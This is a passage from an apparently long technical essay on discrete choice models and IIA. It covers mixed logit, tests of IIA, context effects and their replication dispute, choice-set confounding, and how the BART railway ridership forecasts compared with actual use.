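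Other records of a decision, such as response times, may help where choices alone do not. In the drift diffusion model, a person gathers noisy evidence about two options until the evidence for one reaches a threshold. An 80% preference for one option could come from strong evidence and a low threshold, or from weak evidence and a high threshold, but decisions take longer in the second case. Echenique, Fallah and Jordan (2025), in *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data*, note that the model reduces to logit without response times. They fitted it to 100 choices by each participant between smaller, sooner rewards and larger, later ones, then predicted 40 more. The error rate was 6%, and the predictions were more accurate with response times than with choices alone. Using response times also raised the estimated discount factors, so participants appeared more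 patient. The 40 test choices came from the same people doing the same task, so the result does not show whether the improvement carries over to another setting.

### When people have different weights

Most data sets pool choices from many people, often with only one or two from each. Pooled choices can violate the axiom even when every individual obeys it. The table shows this for a population in which half the people give a, b and c the weights 8, 1 and 1, and the other half give them 1, 1 and 8.

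| Menu | People with weights 8, 1, 1 | People with weights 1, 1, 8 | Everyone | Ratio of a to b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | 80%, 10%, 10% | 10%, 10%, 80% | 45%, 10%, 45% | 4.5 |
| a, b | 89%, 11% | 50%, 50% | 69%, 31% | 2.3 |

When c disappears, most of the people who lose their favourite are in the second group, and they split equally between a and b. The number of people choosing b therefore grows by a far larger proportion than the number choosing a.

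If a researcher has one choice per person from the full menu, a single set of weights (4.5, 1 and 4.5) fits the data perfectly. But it predicts that 82% of people will pick a when only a and b are available, and the true figure is 69%. Single choices from more people would not reveal the mistake, but a second choice from each person would. 32.5% of people pick a from the full menu both times, while the single set of weights implies 20%.

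### Mixed logit

The mixed logit model lets the coefficients vary from person to person. The researcher chooses a form for their distribution across the population, such as a normal distribution, and estimates its mean and spread. Varotto, Krueger and Bierlaire (2022), in *Modelling travel behaviour*, describe it as a workhorse of travel research. The probability of a person's whole series of choices is

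P(y_1, …, y_T) = ∫ P(y_1 | β) × … × P(y_T | β) f(β) dβ

where each factor is an ordinary logit probability and f is the distribution of coefficients. The product is inside the integral because the same person, with the same coefficients, made all T choices. The integral usually has no exact solution, so the computer draws many sets of coefficients from f, calculates the product for each and takes the average. The log-likelihood is the sum of the logarithms of these averages. It is no longer guaranteed to be concave, so researchers have to try several starting points.

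The latent class model is a variant in which the population consists of a few groups, each with its own coefficients, like the two in the example. Varotto and colleagues show how the chance of belonging to each group can depend on personal characteristics through a second logit formula, which helps in predicting the choices of new people. If older people in the source data tend to be in the second group, a forecaster can give that group more weight in a town with an older population. Doing so assumes that age and taste are related in the same way in that town as in the source data.

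The choice of distribution can matter a great deal. Hess and Rose fitted models to Danish survey data from 2,197 people, who each made up to eight choices. When they used normal distributions that allowed the time and cost coefficients to be correlated, the estimates implied that about 37% of people would rather spend longer travelling and 10% would rather pay more. Lognormal distributions rule out such preferences and fitted the data better, with a log-likelihood of −9,327 instead of −9,654.

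People may also differ in scale, with some choosing more randomly than others. Fiebig and colleagues (2010), in *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model*, found that models with differences in scale did better on all ten data sets they tested, even after a penalty for extra parameters. Hess and Rose argue that this kind of result can't show that scale varies. When they fitted the Danish data with a model that let only the scale vary, and so treated every difference between people as a difference in scale, the log-likelihood rose from −11,379 to −10,257, but the estimated value of an hour fell from 38 kroner to under 9.

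They then added a random scale to models whose coefficients already varied. This raised the log-likelihood by 307 when the coefficients were normal but by only 3 when they were lognormal, a gain they attribute to simulation error. Multiplying a lognormal coefficient by a lognormal scale gives another lognormal, so the random scale could not add a new shape. The earlier gain could therefore have come from a more flexible distribution instead of from real differences in scale. Fiebig and colleagues' results remain good evidence that simple normal distributions fit badly. The distinction hardly matters when forecasting for new people from the same population, because two descriptions of the same distribution give the same forecasts. It does matter if a forecaster expects only the randomness of choices to change in the target setting and wants to adjust the scale alone.

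### Hierarchical Bayesian estimation

Hierarchical Bayesian estimation usually starts from the same kind of model, with a distribution of coefficients across people, and adds a prior for the mean and spread of that distribution. A common algorithm first draws plausible coefficients for each person, given her choices and the current population distribution. It then draws a new mean and spread, given everyone's current coefficients. After many repetitions of these two steps, the draws show which values are plausible for each person and for the population. The fewer recorded choices a person has, the more her estimates are pulled away from what those choices suggest and toward the population average.

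For a new person with no recorded choices, both methods make a forecast by averaging choice probabilities over the population. In the example with two groups, this gives a 69% probability that she picks a over b. It would be wrong to average the utilities first and predict the choices of an "average person". That gives weights of 2.83, 1 and 2.83, which nobody in the population has, and the forecast for b on the full menu would be 15% instead of 10%.

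A single choice by the new person can improve the forecast considerably. If she picks a from the full menu, the probability that she belongs to the first group rises from 50% to 89%, and the probability that she will pick a over b rises from 69% to 85%. If she picks c, the probability that she will pick a over b falls from 69% to 54%. Researchers who fit a mixed logit model by maximum likelihood can make the same calculation, but they usually treat the estimated population distribution as exact. The Bayesian forecast also includes uncertainty about that distribution, which is especially useful when the source sample is small. Both methods still assume that the new person comes from the same population, or from one whose differences the model already describes.

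### Collecting choices that will support a transfer

A forecaster who can design the source study should vary the menus and assign them at random. Suppose a chain sells only a and b in shops where its customers belong to the first group, and sells all three options in shops where they belong to the second. The ratio of a to b is then 8 in the first shops and 1 in the second, and nobody could tell from sales alone whether the menu or the customers caused the gap. With random assignment, both menus reach the same mix of people, and the ratio is 2.3 with two options and 4.5 with three. A gap that remains under random assignment can come from differences between people, as here, or from individuals who break the rule. Asking each person to choose several times, from more than one menu, helps distinguish these two causes.

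Attributes should vary widely across the observed choices. If each minute of travel lowers utility by 0.02, a five-minute difference between two otherwise identical routes raises the probability of choosing the faster one only from 50% to 52.5%. After 100 such comparisons, the standard error of the time coefficient is 0.04, twice the coefficient. With a 40-minute difference, it is about 0.005. But if the difference is so large that everyone takes the faster route, the coefficient has no finite estimate. Attributes also need to vary separately. If the faster route always costs one krone more for each minute it saves, the effects of time and money cannot be separated, and the model will fail in a town with different fares.

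Varotto and colleagues note that surveys of hypothetical choices can specify the options precisely and include services that don't exist yet, but may lack realism. They mention combining survey answers with real choices as one way to use the strengths of both. In studies of real journeys, people typically report the trips they made, and analysts calculate the times and costs of all the available options from the transport network. A survey might instead describe the journey from door to door. A coefficient of −0.02 per minute fitted to door-to-door times would give the wrong forecast if the target data counted only minutes on the train, even if travellers in both places cared equally about their time. The forecaster therefore needs to define each attribute before collecting the source data, using measurements that will also be available in the target setting.

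## Testing whether the menu changes relative preferences

A logit model's forecasts for other menus rely on IIA, however well the model fits the source data. The best-known reason to doubt IIA comes from Debreu's 1960 review of Luce's book. Debreu's example used recordings of classical music, but economists now usually use buses, as Blavatskyy (2023) does. Suppose a commuter can drive or take a blue bus, and does each half the time. The bus company then adds a red bus that is identical except for its colour.

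Under Luce's rule, the car and the blue bus have equal weights. The red bus is as good as the blue one, so it gets the same weight, and each option has a probability of one third. But if the commuter doesn't care about colour, she should go on driving half the time and split her bus trips between the two buses, which gives probabilities of one half, one quarter and one quarter. A bus company that trusted Luce's rule would expect to raise its share of her trips from 50% to 67% by painting some of its buses red. Refitting the weights wouldn't help, because her choices between pairs already require all three weights to be equal.

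Gul and colleagues trace the problem to shared attributes, because options that have more in common compete more with each other. They add that a forecaster can't identify duplicates by looking at the options, because some people may care about a difference in colour. Two options are duplicates if swapping one for the other doesn't change the probability of choosing any of the rest, which can only be tested by observing choices.

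### Similarity, attraction and compromise

Regularity, a weaker condition than IIA, requires that adding an option never raises the probability of choosing one already on the menu. Luce's rule always satisfies it, because a new option can only increase the sum of the weights. The commuter's choices violate IIA, because the ratio of car to blue bus goes from 1 to 2, but they satisfy regularity, because neither share rises. Pooling people with different tastes can also violate IIA. But if each person's choices satisfy regularity and menus don't depend on tastes, the pooled choices satisfy it too, because the average probability of picking an option can't rise if nobody becomes more likely to pick it.

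In Debreu's pattern, which the psychologist Amos Tversky called the similarity effect, a new option takes a disproportionate share from the options most like it. One experiment in *The Limits of Attraction* (Frederick, Lee and Baskin, 2014) produced this pattern, although it was designed to look for a different one. About 1,000 web users chose between a $503 television with a sharp picture and a $350 television with a medium one, with photographs showing the quality. Another 1,000 could also choose a $339 television with a poor picture.

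| | $503, sharp | $350, medium | $339, poor | Ratio of sharp to medium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two televisions | 76% | 24% | – | 3.2 |
| Three televisions | 70% | 17% | 13% | 4.0 |

The $350 set lost more than a quarter of its buyers, while the $503 set lost only about a twelfth. This breaks IIA but not regularity. But Frederick and colleagues suspected that people who chose the poor set were clicking at random to get past the question. If so, about four in ten respondents were clicking at random. Without them, the share choosing the sharp picture is 92% with two televisions and 93% with three, so the careful respondents may have obeyed IIA. The pooled data would then break IIA because they mix two groups, as in the two-group population in the previous section.

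The attraction effect works in the opposite direction, because the new option helps the one it most resembles. Huber, Payne and Puto's *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives* (1982) introduced it as a violation of regularity. The added option, or decoy, is worse in every respect than one existing option but not the other. In a test by Frederick and colleagues, people chose between a 73% chance of winning $197 and a 28% chance of winning $516. The decoy was a 23% chance of winning $507, which has a lower chance and a smaller prize than the second gamble but a larger prize than the first. Adding it raised the share of people who chose the $516 gamble from 14% to 28%. This breaks both IIA and regularity, and pooling different people can't explain it, because people were randomly assigned to see the decoy or not.

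In the compromise effect, an option gains share when a new option makes it the middle of the range. In a 1992 experiment by Itamar Simonson and Amos Tversky, people split evenly between two cameras priced at about $170 and $240. When a second group could also choose a $470 camera, 57% picked the $240 one, and the rest divided about equally between the other two. The ratio of people choosing the $240 camera to those choosing the $170 one rose from 1 to about 2.6, clearly violating IIA. The rise from 50% to 57% would also violate regularity, but with roughly a hundred people in each group, it could easily be chance.

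### The replication dispute

The attraction effect became one of the most popular findings in marketing research, but in 2014 two teams reported that they could seldom find it. Frederick and colleagues ran 38 studies and concluded that the effect depends on showing every attribute as a number. For example, when the gambles above showed the chance of winning as a shaded wheel instead of a percentage, the decoy raised the share of the $516 gamble only from 24% to 26%.

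They found a significant effect in four of the five comparisons that used only numbers, and in two of the five that added a picture or a verbal description to the numbers. They found none in the other 27, where people tasted drinks, looked at photographs or judged something else without numbers. They also failed to reproduce five published demonstrations with more natural options. In one study, they found the opposite effect. Adding "Duck Fart Spring Water" to a choice between a spring water and another bottled water cut the original spring water's share from 70% to 52%, even though only 2% chose the added one. The other bottled water's share therefore rose, which also violates regularity. This result was significant at the 1% level, but one such result in 27 could be due to chance.

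*More Evidence Challenging the Robustness and Usefulness of the Attraction Effect* (Yang and Lynn, 2014) reports reliable attraction effects in 11 of 91 attempts across 23 product classes. That is probably more than chance would produce, but far too few for a retailer to rely on.

In *Vices and virtues of misguided replications*, Simonson replied that nobody should expect the effect when people care much more about something else, or when they are unlikely to notice that one option dominates another. He maintained that it often appears in well-designed studies and in real markets, particularly when price is one of the attributes. Huber, Payne and Puto defended the effect chiefly as a test of a theoretical assumption, and they too listed conditions that suppress it. This defence is reasonable, but if the effect vanishes whenever people have strong preferences or overlook the dominance, a forecaster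 has to know whether either is true in the target setting before she can predict it.

Later results have mostly narrowed the effect's range further. Trendl, Stewart and Mullett (2020), in *A Zero Attraction Effect in Naturalistic Choice*, reported no effect with more realistic options. Some experimenters have obtained it with pictures, though, and *Preferential attraction effects with visual stimuli* (2023) examines whether the effect depends on attributes being quantitative or qualitative, rather than on whether they are shown as numbers or images. Few people now dispute that the effect exists when options are presented in tables of numbers. Many choice surveys present options this way, so a model fitted to such a survey may include a menu effect that is absent from the shop where the forecaster wants to use the model.

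### Testing IIA with fitted coefficients

Experimenters can vary the menu and watch what happens. Researchers who only have records of journeys or purchases usually need a statistical test, and the best known is the one Jerry Hausman and Daniel McFadden published in 1984. The researcher first fits the logit model to everyone's choices. She then removes one option, deletes the people who chose it, and fits the model again as though the others had never been offered it. If IIA holds, both fits estimate the same coefficients and should differ only by chance. For a single coefficient the test statistic is

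H = (b_R − b_F)² / (se_R² − se_F²)

where b is the estimate, se is its standard error, and R and F stand for the reduced and full menus. With several coefficients, the squared gap and the variances become vectors and matrices, but the idea is the same. The variances are subtracted, not added, because the two estimates share data. When the model is right, the full-menu estimate is the more precise of the two, and the variance of the gap between them equals the difference between their variances.

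Suppose the coefficient on cost is −0.50 on the full menu, with a standard error of 0.05, and −0.62 on the reduced menu, with a standard error of 0.08. Then

H = (−0.12)² / (0.0064 − 0.0025) = 0.0144 / 0.0039 = 3.69

The test statistic is below 3.84, the 5% cut-off for one coefficient, so the researcher doesn't reject IIA. But this is weak support for IIA, because the 95% interval for the change in the coefficient runs from −0.24 to just above zero, which means people on the reduced menu could be almost 50% more sensitive to cost.

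The test can also miss changes that matter for transfer, because nobody in the data actually faced the smaller menu. In the earlier two-group population, the ratio of a to b falls from 4.5 to 2.3 when c is removed. But if the model has only option constants, deleting the people who chose c leaves the ratio at 4.5, and the researcher finds no difference. If the model includes measured attributes, she may detect the problem, but only through its effects on the coefficients.

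The test also performs badly in practice. The estimated standard error for the reduced menu is sometimes smaller than the one for the full menu, which makes the statistic negative. Seshadri and Ugander (2020), in *Fundamental Limits of Testing the Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives in Discrete Choice*, review the record of this and related tests. McFadden, Tye and Train proposed the first formal tests in 1977, but these were biased even in large samples. The Hausman–McFadden test and two other replacements compare estimates with and without an option. Fry and Harris found in simulations that practical data sets were far too small for the tests to reject at the nominal rate. Cheng and Long found that the tests often rejected IIA in data from models that satisfied it, even with extremely large samples, and often failed to reject it in data from models that didn't.

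### How much data any test needs

In 1959, Luce estimated that it would take thousands of observations to compare the ratio of two options' choice probabilities in a pair with their ratio when a third option is added. The running example gives a similar figure. With weights of 4, 2 and 1, and 100 choices from each of {a, b} and {a, b, c}, a researcher can measure the change in the ratio of a to b only to within a factor of about 1.8. Measuring it to within 10% takes about 4,100 choices from each menu.

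The above applies to one pair and one triple. Seshadri and Ugander ask how many choices the best possible test would need if IIA might fail on any menu in a collection. Their answer depends on *d*, the sum of the menu sizes, and on δ, the distance between the true choice probabilities and the nearest set that satisfies IIA. Apart from factors that reflect how the menus overlap, the required number of choices grows at least as fast as √*d* / δ², so halving the violation a test must detect quadruples the minimum.

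The proof starts with a person who picks at random from every menu. It then shifts her probabilities slightly, up for some options and down for others, so that each menu's total and each option's total stay the same. The fitted logit weights don't change, because they depend only on these totals. With many large menus, the shifts can be arranged in a huge number of ways, and a reliable test has to detect all of them.

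For the collection of all possible menus, the minimum grows exponentially with the number of options. Going from 10 options to 20 multiplies it by about 23. If the collection contains only pairs, the same increase doubles the minimum, and if the menus form a single large loop, the minimum doesn't grow at all. These are lower bounds without exact constants, so an experimenter can't use them to calculate how many people to recruit, and a test this efficient may not exist. They also apply to the worst case. A planner who suspects that two bus services are near-duplicates can test the few menus that contain both, without having to rule out every other possible effect in large menus.

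### When people's menus depend on their tastes

Even unlimited data can mislead a researcher if different people get different menus, as in the chain of shops in the previous section. *Choice Set Confounding in Discrete Choice* (Tomlinson, Ugander and Benson, 2021) gives an example with pets. A quarter of the population are cat people, who pick a dog a quarter of the time. The rest are dog people, who pick a dog three quarters of the time. Nobody picks a fish, and having one available doesn't change anyone's preferences. But three quarters of the cat people see only a cat and a dog, while three quarters of the dog people see all three animals.

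| In a population of 160 | Cat people | Dog people | Share who pick a dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| See cat and dog | 30 | 30 | 50% |
| See cat, dog and fish | 10 | 90 | 70% |
| Everyone, if menus were random | 40 | 120 | 62.5% |

The dog's share is 20 points higher on the menu with the fish only because people who prefer dogs tend to get that menu. If the fish itself caused the increase, it would violate regularity. A model that attributes the difference to the fish would predict new choices well as long as the menus kept reaching the same people. But if a shop offered fish to everyone, 62.5% of customers would choose a dog, not the 70% the model predicts.

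Tomlinson and colleagues prove that a mixture of people who all obey IIA can generate any choice probabilities if their menus depend on their tastes. Without information about the people, then, no test can distinguish a genuine menu effect from this kind of sorting.

Tomlinson and colleagues argue that sorting explains much of the apparent evidence against IIA in two well-known surveys of how San Francisco residents travelled to work and to the shops. Both surveys contain violations of regularity, so a mixture of tastes with randomly assigned menus can't explain them. When they ignored who the travellers were, adding menu effects to the logit model raised the log-likelihood by 85 for work trips and 96 for shopping trips, both highly significant. Once they allowed utilities to depend on the travellers' characteristics, menu effects added only 20 and 29, with p-values of 0.08 and 0.36. Sorting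 is very likely in these data because the other researchers who built the menus listed walking only for people who lived within four miles of their destination, and driving only for people with a licence and a car in the household. Still, a p-value of 0.08 doesn't show that menu effects are absent from work trips.

In Expedia hotel bookings, by contrast, menu effects raised the log-likelihood by 2,345 without the controls and by 2,294 with them. But the controls, such as the number of children in the party, are poor measures of taste in hotels, so this comparison can't establish whether the menu changes relative preferences.

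A researcher who knows what determined the menus can correct for their influence by estimating the probability that a person with given characteristics would see a given menu, then weighting each choice by the inverse of that probability. In the pet example, the 10 cat people who saw a fish count three times as much as the 30 who didn't, and the dog's share becomes 62.5% on both menus. This works only if the data include every characteristic that links tastes to menus, and if each person could have seen any of the menus. When Tomlinson and colleagues weighted the Expedia data, their estimate of how much high prices put people off became much smaller. Expedia had probably been showing people hotels that already suited them, so price was the main thing left to choose on. The menu effects involving price also shrank, but they didn't disappear.

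### Models that allow the menu to matter

If IIA fails, the forecaster needs a rule for how relative preferences change with the menu. Seshadri and Ugander caution that the violations psychologists have documented often conflict in direction and size, so evidence from one small menu may be a poor guide to another.

The nested logit model, which McFadden developed in the 1970s, is the closest to the logit. The researcher sorts the options into groups, or nests, and gives each nest *k* a number λ_k between 0 and 1. With W_k as the sum of exp(u_j / λ_k) over the options in nest *k*, the probability of an option *i* in that nest is

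P(i) = [ W_k^λ_k / Σ_l W_l^λ_l ] × [ exp(u_i / λ_k) / W_k ]

The first bracket is the probability of choosing the nest, and the second is the probability of choosing the option within it. If every λ is 1, the formula is the ordinary logit. If the two buses are in one nest, the car is in another, and all the utilities are zero, the car's probability is 1 / (1 + 2^λ), which is 33% when λ is 1, 41% when it is 0.5, and close to 50% when it is near zero.

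The model needs only one extra parameter, λ, for each nest with more than one option, but the researcher must decide on the nests. To estimate λ, the data must also include menus with more than one option from the same nest. If people in the source setting only ever had one bus to choose from, λ cancels out of the formula and can't be estimated from their choices. A forecaster predicting the effect of a second bus would then have to guess λ, even though the prediction depends on it.

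In elimination by aspects, which Tversky proposed in 1972, a person thinks of a feature she wants, discards the options without it, and repeats this until one is left. Each feature, or aspect, α has a weight w(α), and the probability of choosing x from menu A is

P(x; A) = Σ_α w(α) P(x; A_α) / Σ_β w(β)

The sum in the numerator runs over the aspects of x, and the sum in the denominator runs over all the aspects on the menu. Both skip any aspect that every option shares. A_α is the menu that remains after the commuter discards the options without α. Suppose "is a car" and "is a bus" each have a weight of 1, and each colour has a tiny weight. She then chooses between car and bus first, picking each about half the time, and uses colour only to choose which bus to take.

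This model can need many parameters, because any group of options might share an aspect of its own. With *n* options there can be up to 2^n − 2 weights, which is 1,022 for ten options. In practice a researcher has to specify the aspects in advance. Gul and colleagues propose a related model, the attribute rule, in which a person picks an attribute by a formula like Luce's and then uses another such formula to pick among the options that have it. In their example, one airline serves two destinations that a traveller likes equally, a second serves only one of them, and a third serves only the other. She picks the first airline three times in four against either rival. When all three are available, Luce's rule implies that she will pick it 60% of the time, but the attribute rule implies 50%, because each destination now has two airlines to choose between.

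Nested logit, elimination by aspects and the attribute rule all satisfy regularity, so they can reproduce the similarity effect but not the attraction effect. Context-dependent models can reproduce both. Seshadri, Peysakhovich and Ugander (2019), in *Discovering Context Effects from Raw Choice Data*, let every option on the menu change the utility of every other:

u_i(C) = Σ_j p_ij

where the sum runs over the other options on menu C, and p_ij is the effect of having option j there on the utility of option i. The probabilities then follow from the usual logit formula. This takes *n*(*n* − 1) parameters, or 90 for ten options. Seshadri and colleagues describe it as a second-order approximation to a fully general model, meaning that it includes the effects of options one at a time but not in combination.

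The missing combinations matter as soon as the menu grows. The model fits the commuter's choices if p is −0.69 between the two buses and zero everywhere else. Each bus then halves the other's weight, giving the car a share of one half and each bus one quarter. If a green bus is added, the other two buses each halve a bus's weight, reducing it to a quarter, and the car's share rises to 57%. The model therefore predicts that a third bus will make the commuter drive more, even though it fits every menu of two or three options perfectly.

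| Model | Car's share: one bus | Two buses | Three buses | Parameters for ten options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 50% | 33% | 25% | 10 |
| Nested logit, λ near 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 10, plus one per nest |
| Elimination by aspects, tiny colour weights | 50% | 50% | 50% | up to 1,022 |
| Context-dependent | 50% | 50% | 57% | 90 |

A version that uses attributes needs fewer parameters when there are many options. *Learning Interpretable Feature Context Effects in Discrete Choice* (2020) presents a model in which the coefficients on an option's attributes shift with the average attributes of the menu, so people might, for example, pay less attention to price when everything is expensive. With five attributes, this takes 30 parameters instead of the 5 needed with fixed coefficients, however many hotels there are, and a forecaster can apply the model to hotels that aren't in the data. In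 this model, unlike in mixed logit, the menu changes each individual's preferences.

Choices alone don't establish that the menu changes relative preferences. Tomlinson and colleagues show that treating the menu as a stand-in for unknown personal characteristics leads to essentially the same formula as the context-dependent model, even though nobody's preferences depend on the menu in that derivation. Similarly, under certain assumptions, the attribute version of the model approximates the choices of people with fixed tastes whose recommender system shows them items they are likely to want. Either interpretation supports forecasts for new people who get their menus in the same way, but forecasting what happens when someone changes the menus requires the interpretation in which preferences depend on the menu.

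The improvements in fit on the San Francisco and Expedia data are therefore not evidence that the extra parameters carry over to new menus. Tomlinson and colleagues scored the models on the kinds of menus people already had, and they had no Expedia choices from reassigned menus. They tested transfer directly on simulated people, who chose among 20 items and whose preferences depended on the menu. The more closely the menus followed people's tastes, the better the context-dependent model predicted further choices from such menus, and the worse it predicted choices from random ones. A version that also included the simulated people's characteristics did carry over to random menus. But it had the same form as the model that generated the choices, and its data included every characteristic that affected tastes. Forecasters of real choices can't count on either condition.

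## Predicting the use of an option that did not yet exist

A planner deciding whether to build a railway has no records of anyone choosing it. If she has a logit model of how people travel now, she can calculate the railway's utility from its expected journey time and fare, then add the railway to the menu. Under IIA, she can leave the existing utilities unchanged. IIA also implies that adding the railway reduces a person's probability of choosing each existing option, such as driving or taking the bus, by the same percentage.

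But the railway's utility also includes an option constant, and existing choices provide no direct evidence about it. The household member from the first section drives alone, shares a car or takes public transport with probabilities of 57%, 35% and 9%. If the railway takes 35 minutes and each minute lowers utility by 0.02, its utility is −0.7 plus the constant.

| Constant of the railway | Utility | Forecast share |
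|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1.7 | 4% |
| 0, as for existing public transport | −0.7 | 10% |
| 1 | 0.3 | 24% |

In this model, a constant of 1 is equivalent to 50 minutes of travel. A constant of that size is not extreme, since the constant for driving alone is 1.1.

### The BART forecasts

The best-known test of such a forecast is McFadden's, for San Francisco's BART railway. *The Path to Discrete-Choice Models* (McFadden, 2002) reports an official forecast that BART would carry about 15% of work trips. That forecast was loosely based on a gravity model, which predicts the flow of travellers between two zones from their sizes and the travel time between them, and McFadden thought boosterism had raised it further. His team forecast 6.3%, and the actual share in 1975 was 6.2%.

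Melvin Webber, one of the Berkeley researchers who studied BART's effects, also wrote in ACCESS Magazine that before the trains ran, McFadden projected half as many riders as BART did, and was right. BART had expected 258,500 riders for 1975 and got 131,400.

*A Summary of the Results of a Validation Test* (Train, 1977) reported a much less accurate forecast from the same research project. Train fitted a logit model to 771 workers surveyed before BART opened, of whom 429 drove alone, 178 shared a car, 134 walked to a bus and 30 drove to one. The model included cost relative to wages, time in the vehicle, walking and waiting times, and household characteristics such as the number of cars.

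People could reach BART on foot, by bus or by car, so Train added three options to the menu. He calculated their times and costs from the transport network, but he had to choose their constants by analogy. He gave BART reached by car the constant for a bus reached by car, and gave the other two options the constant for a bus reached on foot. He then applied the model to workers surveyed after BART opened. His percentages correspond to 43 BART users in a sample of 635.

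| Way to work | Forecast, full menu | Actual | Forecast, without BART on foot | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving alone | 53.2% | 59.5% | 55.8% | 59.9% |
| Sharing a car | 21.0% | 21.6% | 22.9% | 21.7% |
| Bus | 13.6% | 12.1% | 14.9% | 12.2% |
| BART, on foot | 7.53% | 0.63% | – | – |
| BART, by bus | 0.8% | 0.9% | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| BART, by car | 3.9% | 5.2% | 5.3% | 5.2% |
| All BART | 12.3% | 6.8% | 6.3% | 6.2% |

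On the full menu, the model predicted that about 48 of the 635 workers would walk to BART, but only four did. It predicted a total BART share of 12.3%, when the actual share was 6.8%, and a share for all public transport of 25.9%, when the actual share was 18.9%. Chance can't explain the BART error, because a 95% interval for the actual share runs from about 5% to 9%.

### Where the 6.3% came from

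The last two columns of the table show why the same project reported both a near-perfect forecast and a poor one. To test the model on the remaining options, Train removed BART on foot from every menu and dropped the four people who had chosen it. BART's predicted share fell to 6.3%, against an actual 6.2%. When the bus options are combined into one group and the BART options into another, all eight percentages match those in McFadden's article, which doesn't mention the removal.

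The famous 6.3% almost certainly comes from the same model and sample as the 12.3%, after Train removed the option the model predicted worst. The coefficients date from before the opening, but nobody could have calculated this 6.3% then, because it depends on knowing which option to remove and on a sample surveyed later. McFadden may have made an earlier projection, as Webber's account suggests, but neither McFadden nor Webber describes the model or sample behind one. It is unclear whether Train's 635 workers were among the people McFadden remembers interviewing in 1973 and again in 1975.

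Train's calculation was a reasonable diagnostic, and under IIA it is a legitimate way to predict choices among the remaining options, but it does not forecast how many people would use BART. The forecast of BART use is 12.3%, which is closer to the official forecast of 15% than to the actual share of 6.2%, although the official forecast covered all work trips and Train's covered only a sample. The match between 6.3% and 6.2% is also partly luck, because the actual share is based on 39 BART users among 631 workers and has a margin of error of about two percentage points.

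### Why the model overpredicted

Train first suspected that IIA caused the overprediction. If the five public transport options are partial duplicates, like the red and blue buses, a logit model will exaggerate their combined share. He therefore fitted two models in which a person first chooses between driving alone, sharing a car and public transport, and then picks a kind of public transport. In the first step, the "Maximum" model gave public transport the attributes of the person's most likely public transport option, while the "Log-sum" model, a relative of nested logit, combined the attributes of all five. The Maximum model overpredicted public transport use by 35% and the Log-sum model by 22%, compared with 37% for the logit model.

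He concluded that IIA was not the main cause. That seems right, though the Log-sum model removed about two fifths of the excess, a larger improvement than he suggests in his summary.

The constant was a bigger problem. When Train fitted a model of the same form to the workers surveyed after the opening, the constant for BART reached on foot was significantly lower than the one for a bus reached on foot. This partly restates the error, since a fitted constant always reproduces the observed share, but it also shows that re-estimating the other coefficients was not enough to close the gap. If all the workers had been alike, matching the observed share would have required lowering the constant by about 2.6, equivalent to adding 37 minutes of walking to each round trip.

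It is harder to say what the constant stood for. Many BART stations had car parks around them, so Train tested whether people disliked walking to BART more than walking to a bus. He also tested whether they valued time on board, the initial wait, or the wait between connections differently for BART than for buses. He found no significant differences, but with so few BART users he could easily have missed one.

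The data also contained a mistake. Train's team had built the 1975 transport network on a computer by taking a plan for 1980 and deleting bus lines that did not exist yet, but they didn't lengthen the walks to the remaining lines. As a result, the average walk to a bus was 1.78 times as long in the sample from before BART opened as in the later one, although the bus system had hardly changed. Understating the walks makes buses look too attractive, which fits the overprediction of bus use that remained after Train removed the option of walking to BART. He expected a smaller error of the same kind for people taking a bus to BART. That forecast was also too high, but by less than one person, which is too little to support the explanation.

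Train called his conclusions tentative and was having the walking times recalculated by hand so that he could repeat the test. A new constant fitted to these data would have absorbed part of any error in those times, and a planner who used the constant in another city would have introduced that error into the forecasts there.

### Setting the constant of a new option

The usual starting point is the constant of the most similar existing option. *Incremental* logit does this without calculating the constant explicitly. *Exploring Preferences for Transportation Modes in the City of Munich* (2022) describes its use for adding ride-hailing to a travel model, with the metro as the reference. The forecaster takes the reference option's current share and adjusts it for the differences in time and cost, holding everything else fixed, including the constant:

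weight of new option = current share of reference × exp(change in utility from time and cost)

She then divides this weight by the sum of the weight and the current shares. In the railway example, existing public transport has a share of 8.5%, and saving 15 minutes multiplies it by exp(0.3), giving a weight of 0.115. The railway's share is 0.115/1.115, or 10%, as in the middle row of the first table. The method is convenient, but it makes the same assumption that failed for BART, where walking to a train and walking to a bus also seemed similar enough. A forecaster should at least repeat the calculation with higher and lower constants and report the range.

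A stated-choice survey can provide evidence about the new option's constant. Respondents choose between described journeys, some of which include the new option, and the researcher estimates the constant along with the other coefficients. Fiebig and Yoo note that a new product may have no other practical source of data. McFadden believes that well-designed questions of this kind have greatly improved forecasts for innovative products since the 1970s, though his article gives no example of a forecast checked against sales or ridership.

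The survey's constant can't simply go into a model of real choices, because the two may differ in scale. If the survey also includes an existing option, such as the bus, the forecaster can carry over only the difference between the two constants:

c_new = c_bus + (c′_new − c′_bus) / θ

The primes mark constants from the survey, and θ is the scale of the survey choices relative to real ones. Suppose the time coefficient is −0.04 in the survey and −0.02 in real choices. If people value time equally in both, θ is 2. A railway constant that is 0.6 above the bus constant in the survey should then be 0.3 above it in the forecast. If we treat existing public transport in the railway example as the bus, the railway's predicted share is 13%. Without dividing by θ, it would be 17%.

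Subtracting the bus constant removes any enthusiasm that respondents express for public transport in general, but not any extra enthusiasm they express for the railway because it is new. The choice of reference can also be unclear. For example, when an advanced train replaces an ordinary one, respondents may see it as an improved version or as something different. Cherchi and Ortúzar (2006), in *On fitting mode specific constants in the presence of new options*, studied this problem with data from a travel corridor west of Cagliari, in Sardinia, and found no practical method that works for every purpose.

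Buckell and Hess, working with survey data from American smokers, warn that hypothetical answers can bias both the constants and people's apparent responses to attributes. They used real-world data to correct the scale and the constants. A forecaster can do the same for products already on sale, but a new product has no market share to match before its launch.

The other coefficients can also prove wrong when compared with real outcomes. West, Börjesson and Engelson (2016) evaluated the forecast for Gothenburg's congestion charge, introduced in 2013. The forecast was close for peak traffic but underpredicted the fall in traffic at other times, and they had to adjust the values of time from a stated-choice survey to fit what drivers did. The charge put a new price on existing routes, so forecasters can't assume that survey answers are accurate even when they have no new constant to guess.

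### Errors that a correct total can hide

McFadden acknowledges that his team was partly "right for the wrong reasons". They overestimated how willing people were to walk to public transport and how many would still take the bus, and underestimated the importance of reaching BART by car or bus. Train's forecast for the full menu was that 61% of BART users would walk to the station and 32% would drive, but 9% walked and 77% drove. A planner who used that forecast to design stations would have built far too few parking spaces, even if the total number of BART users had been right.

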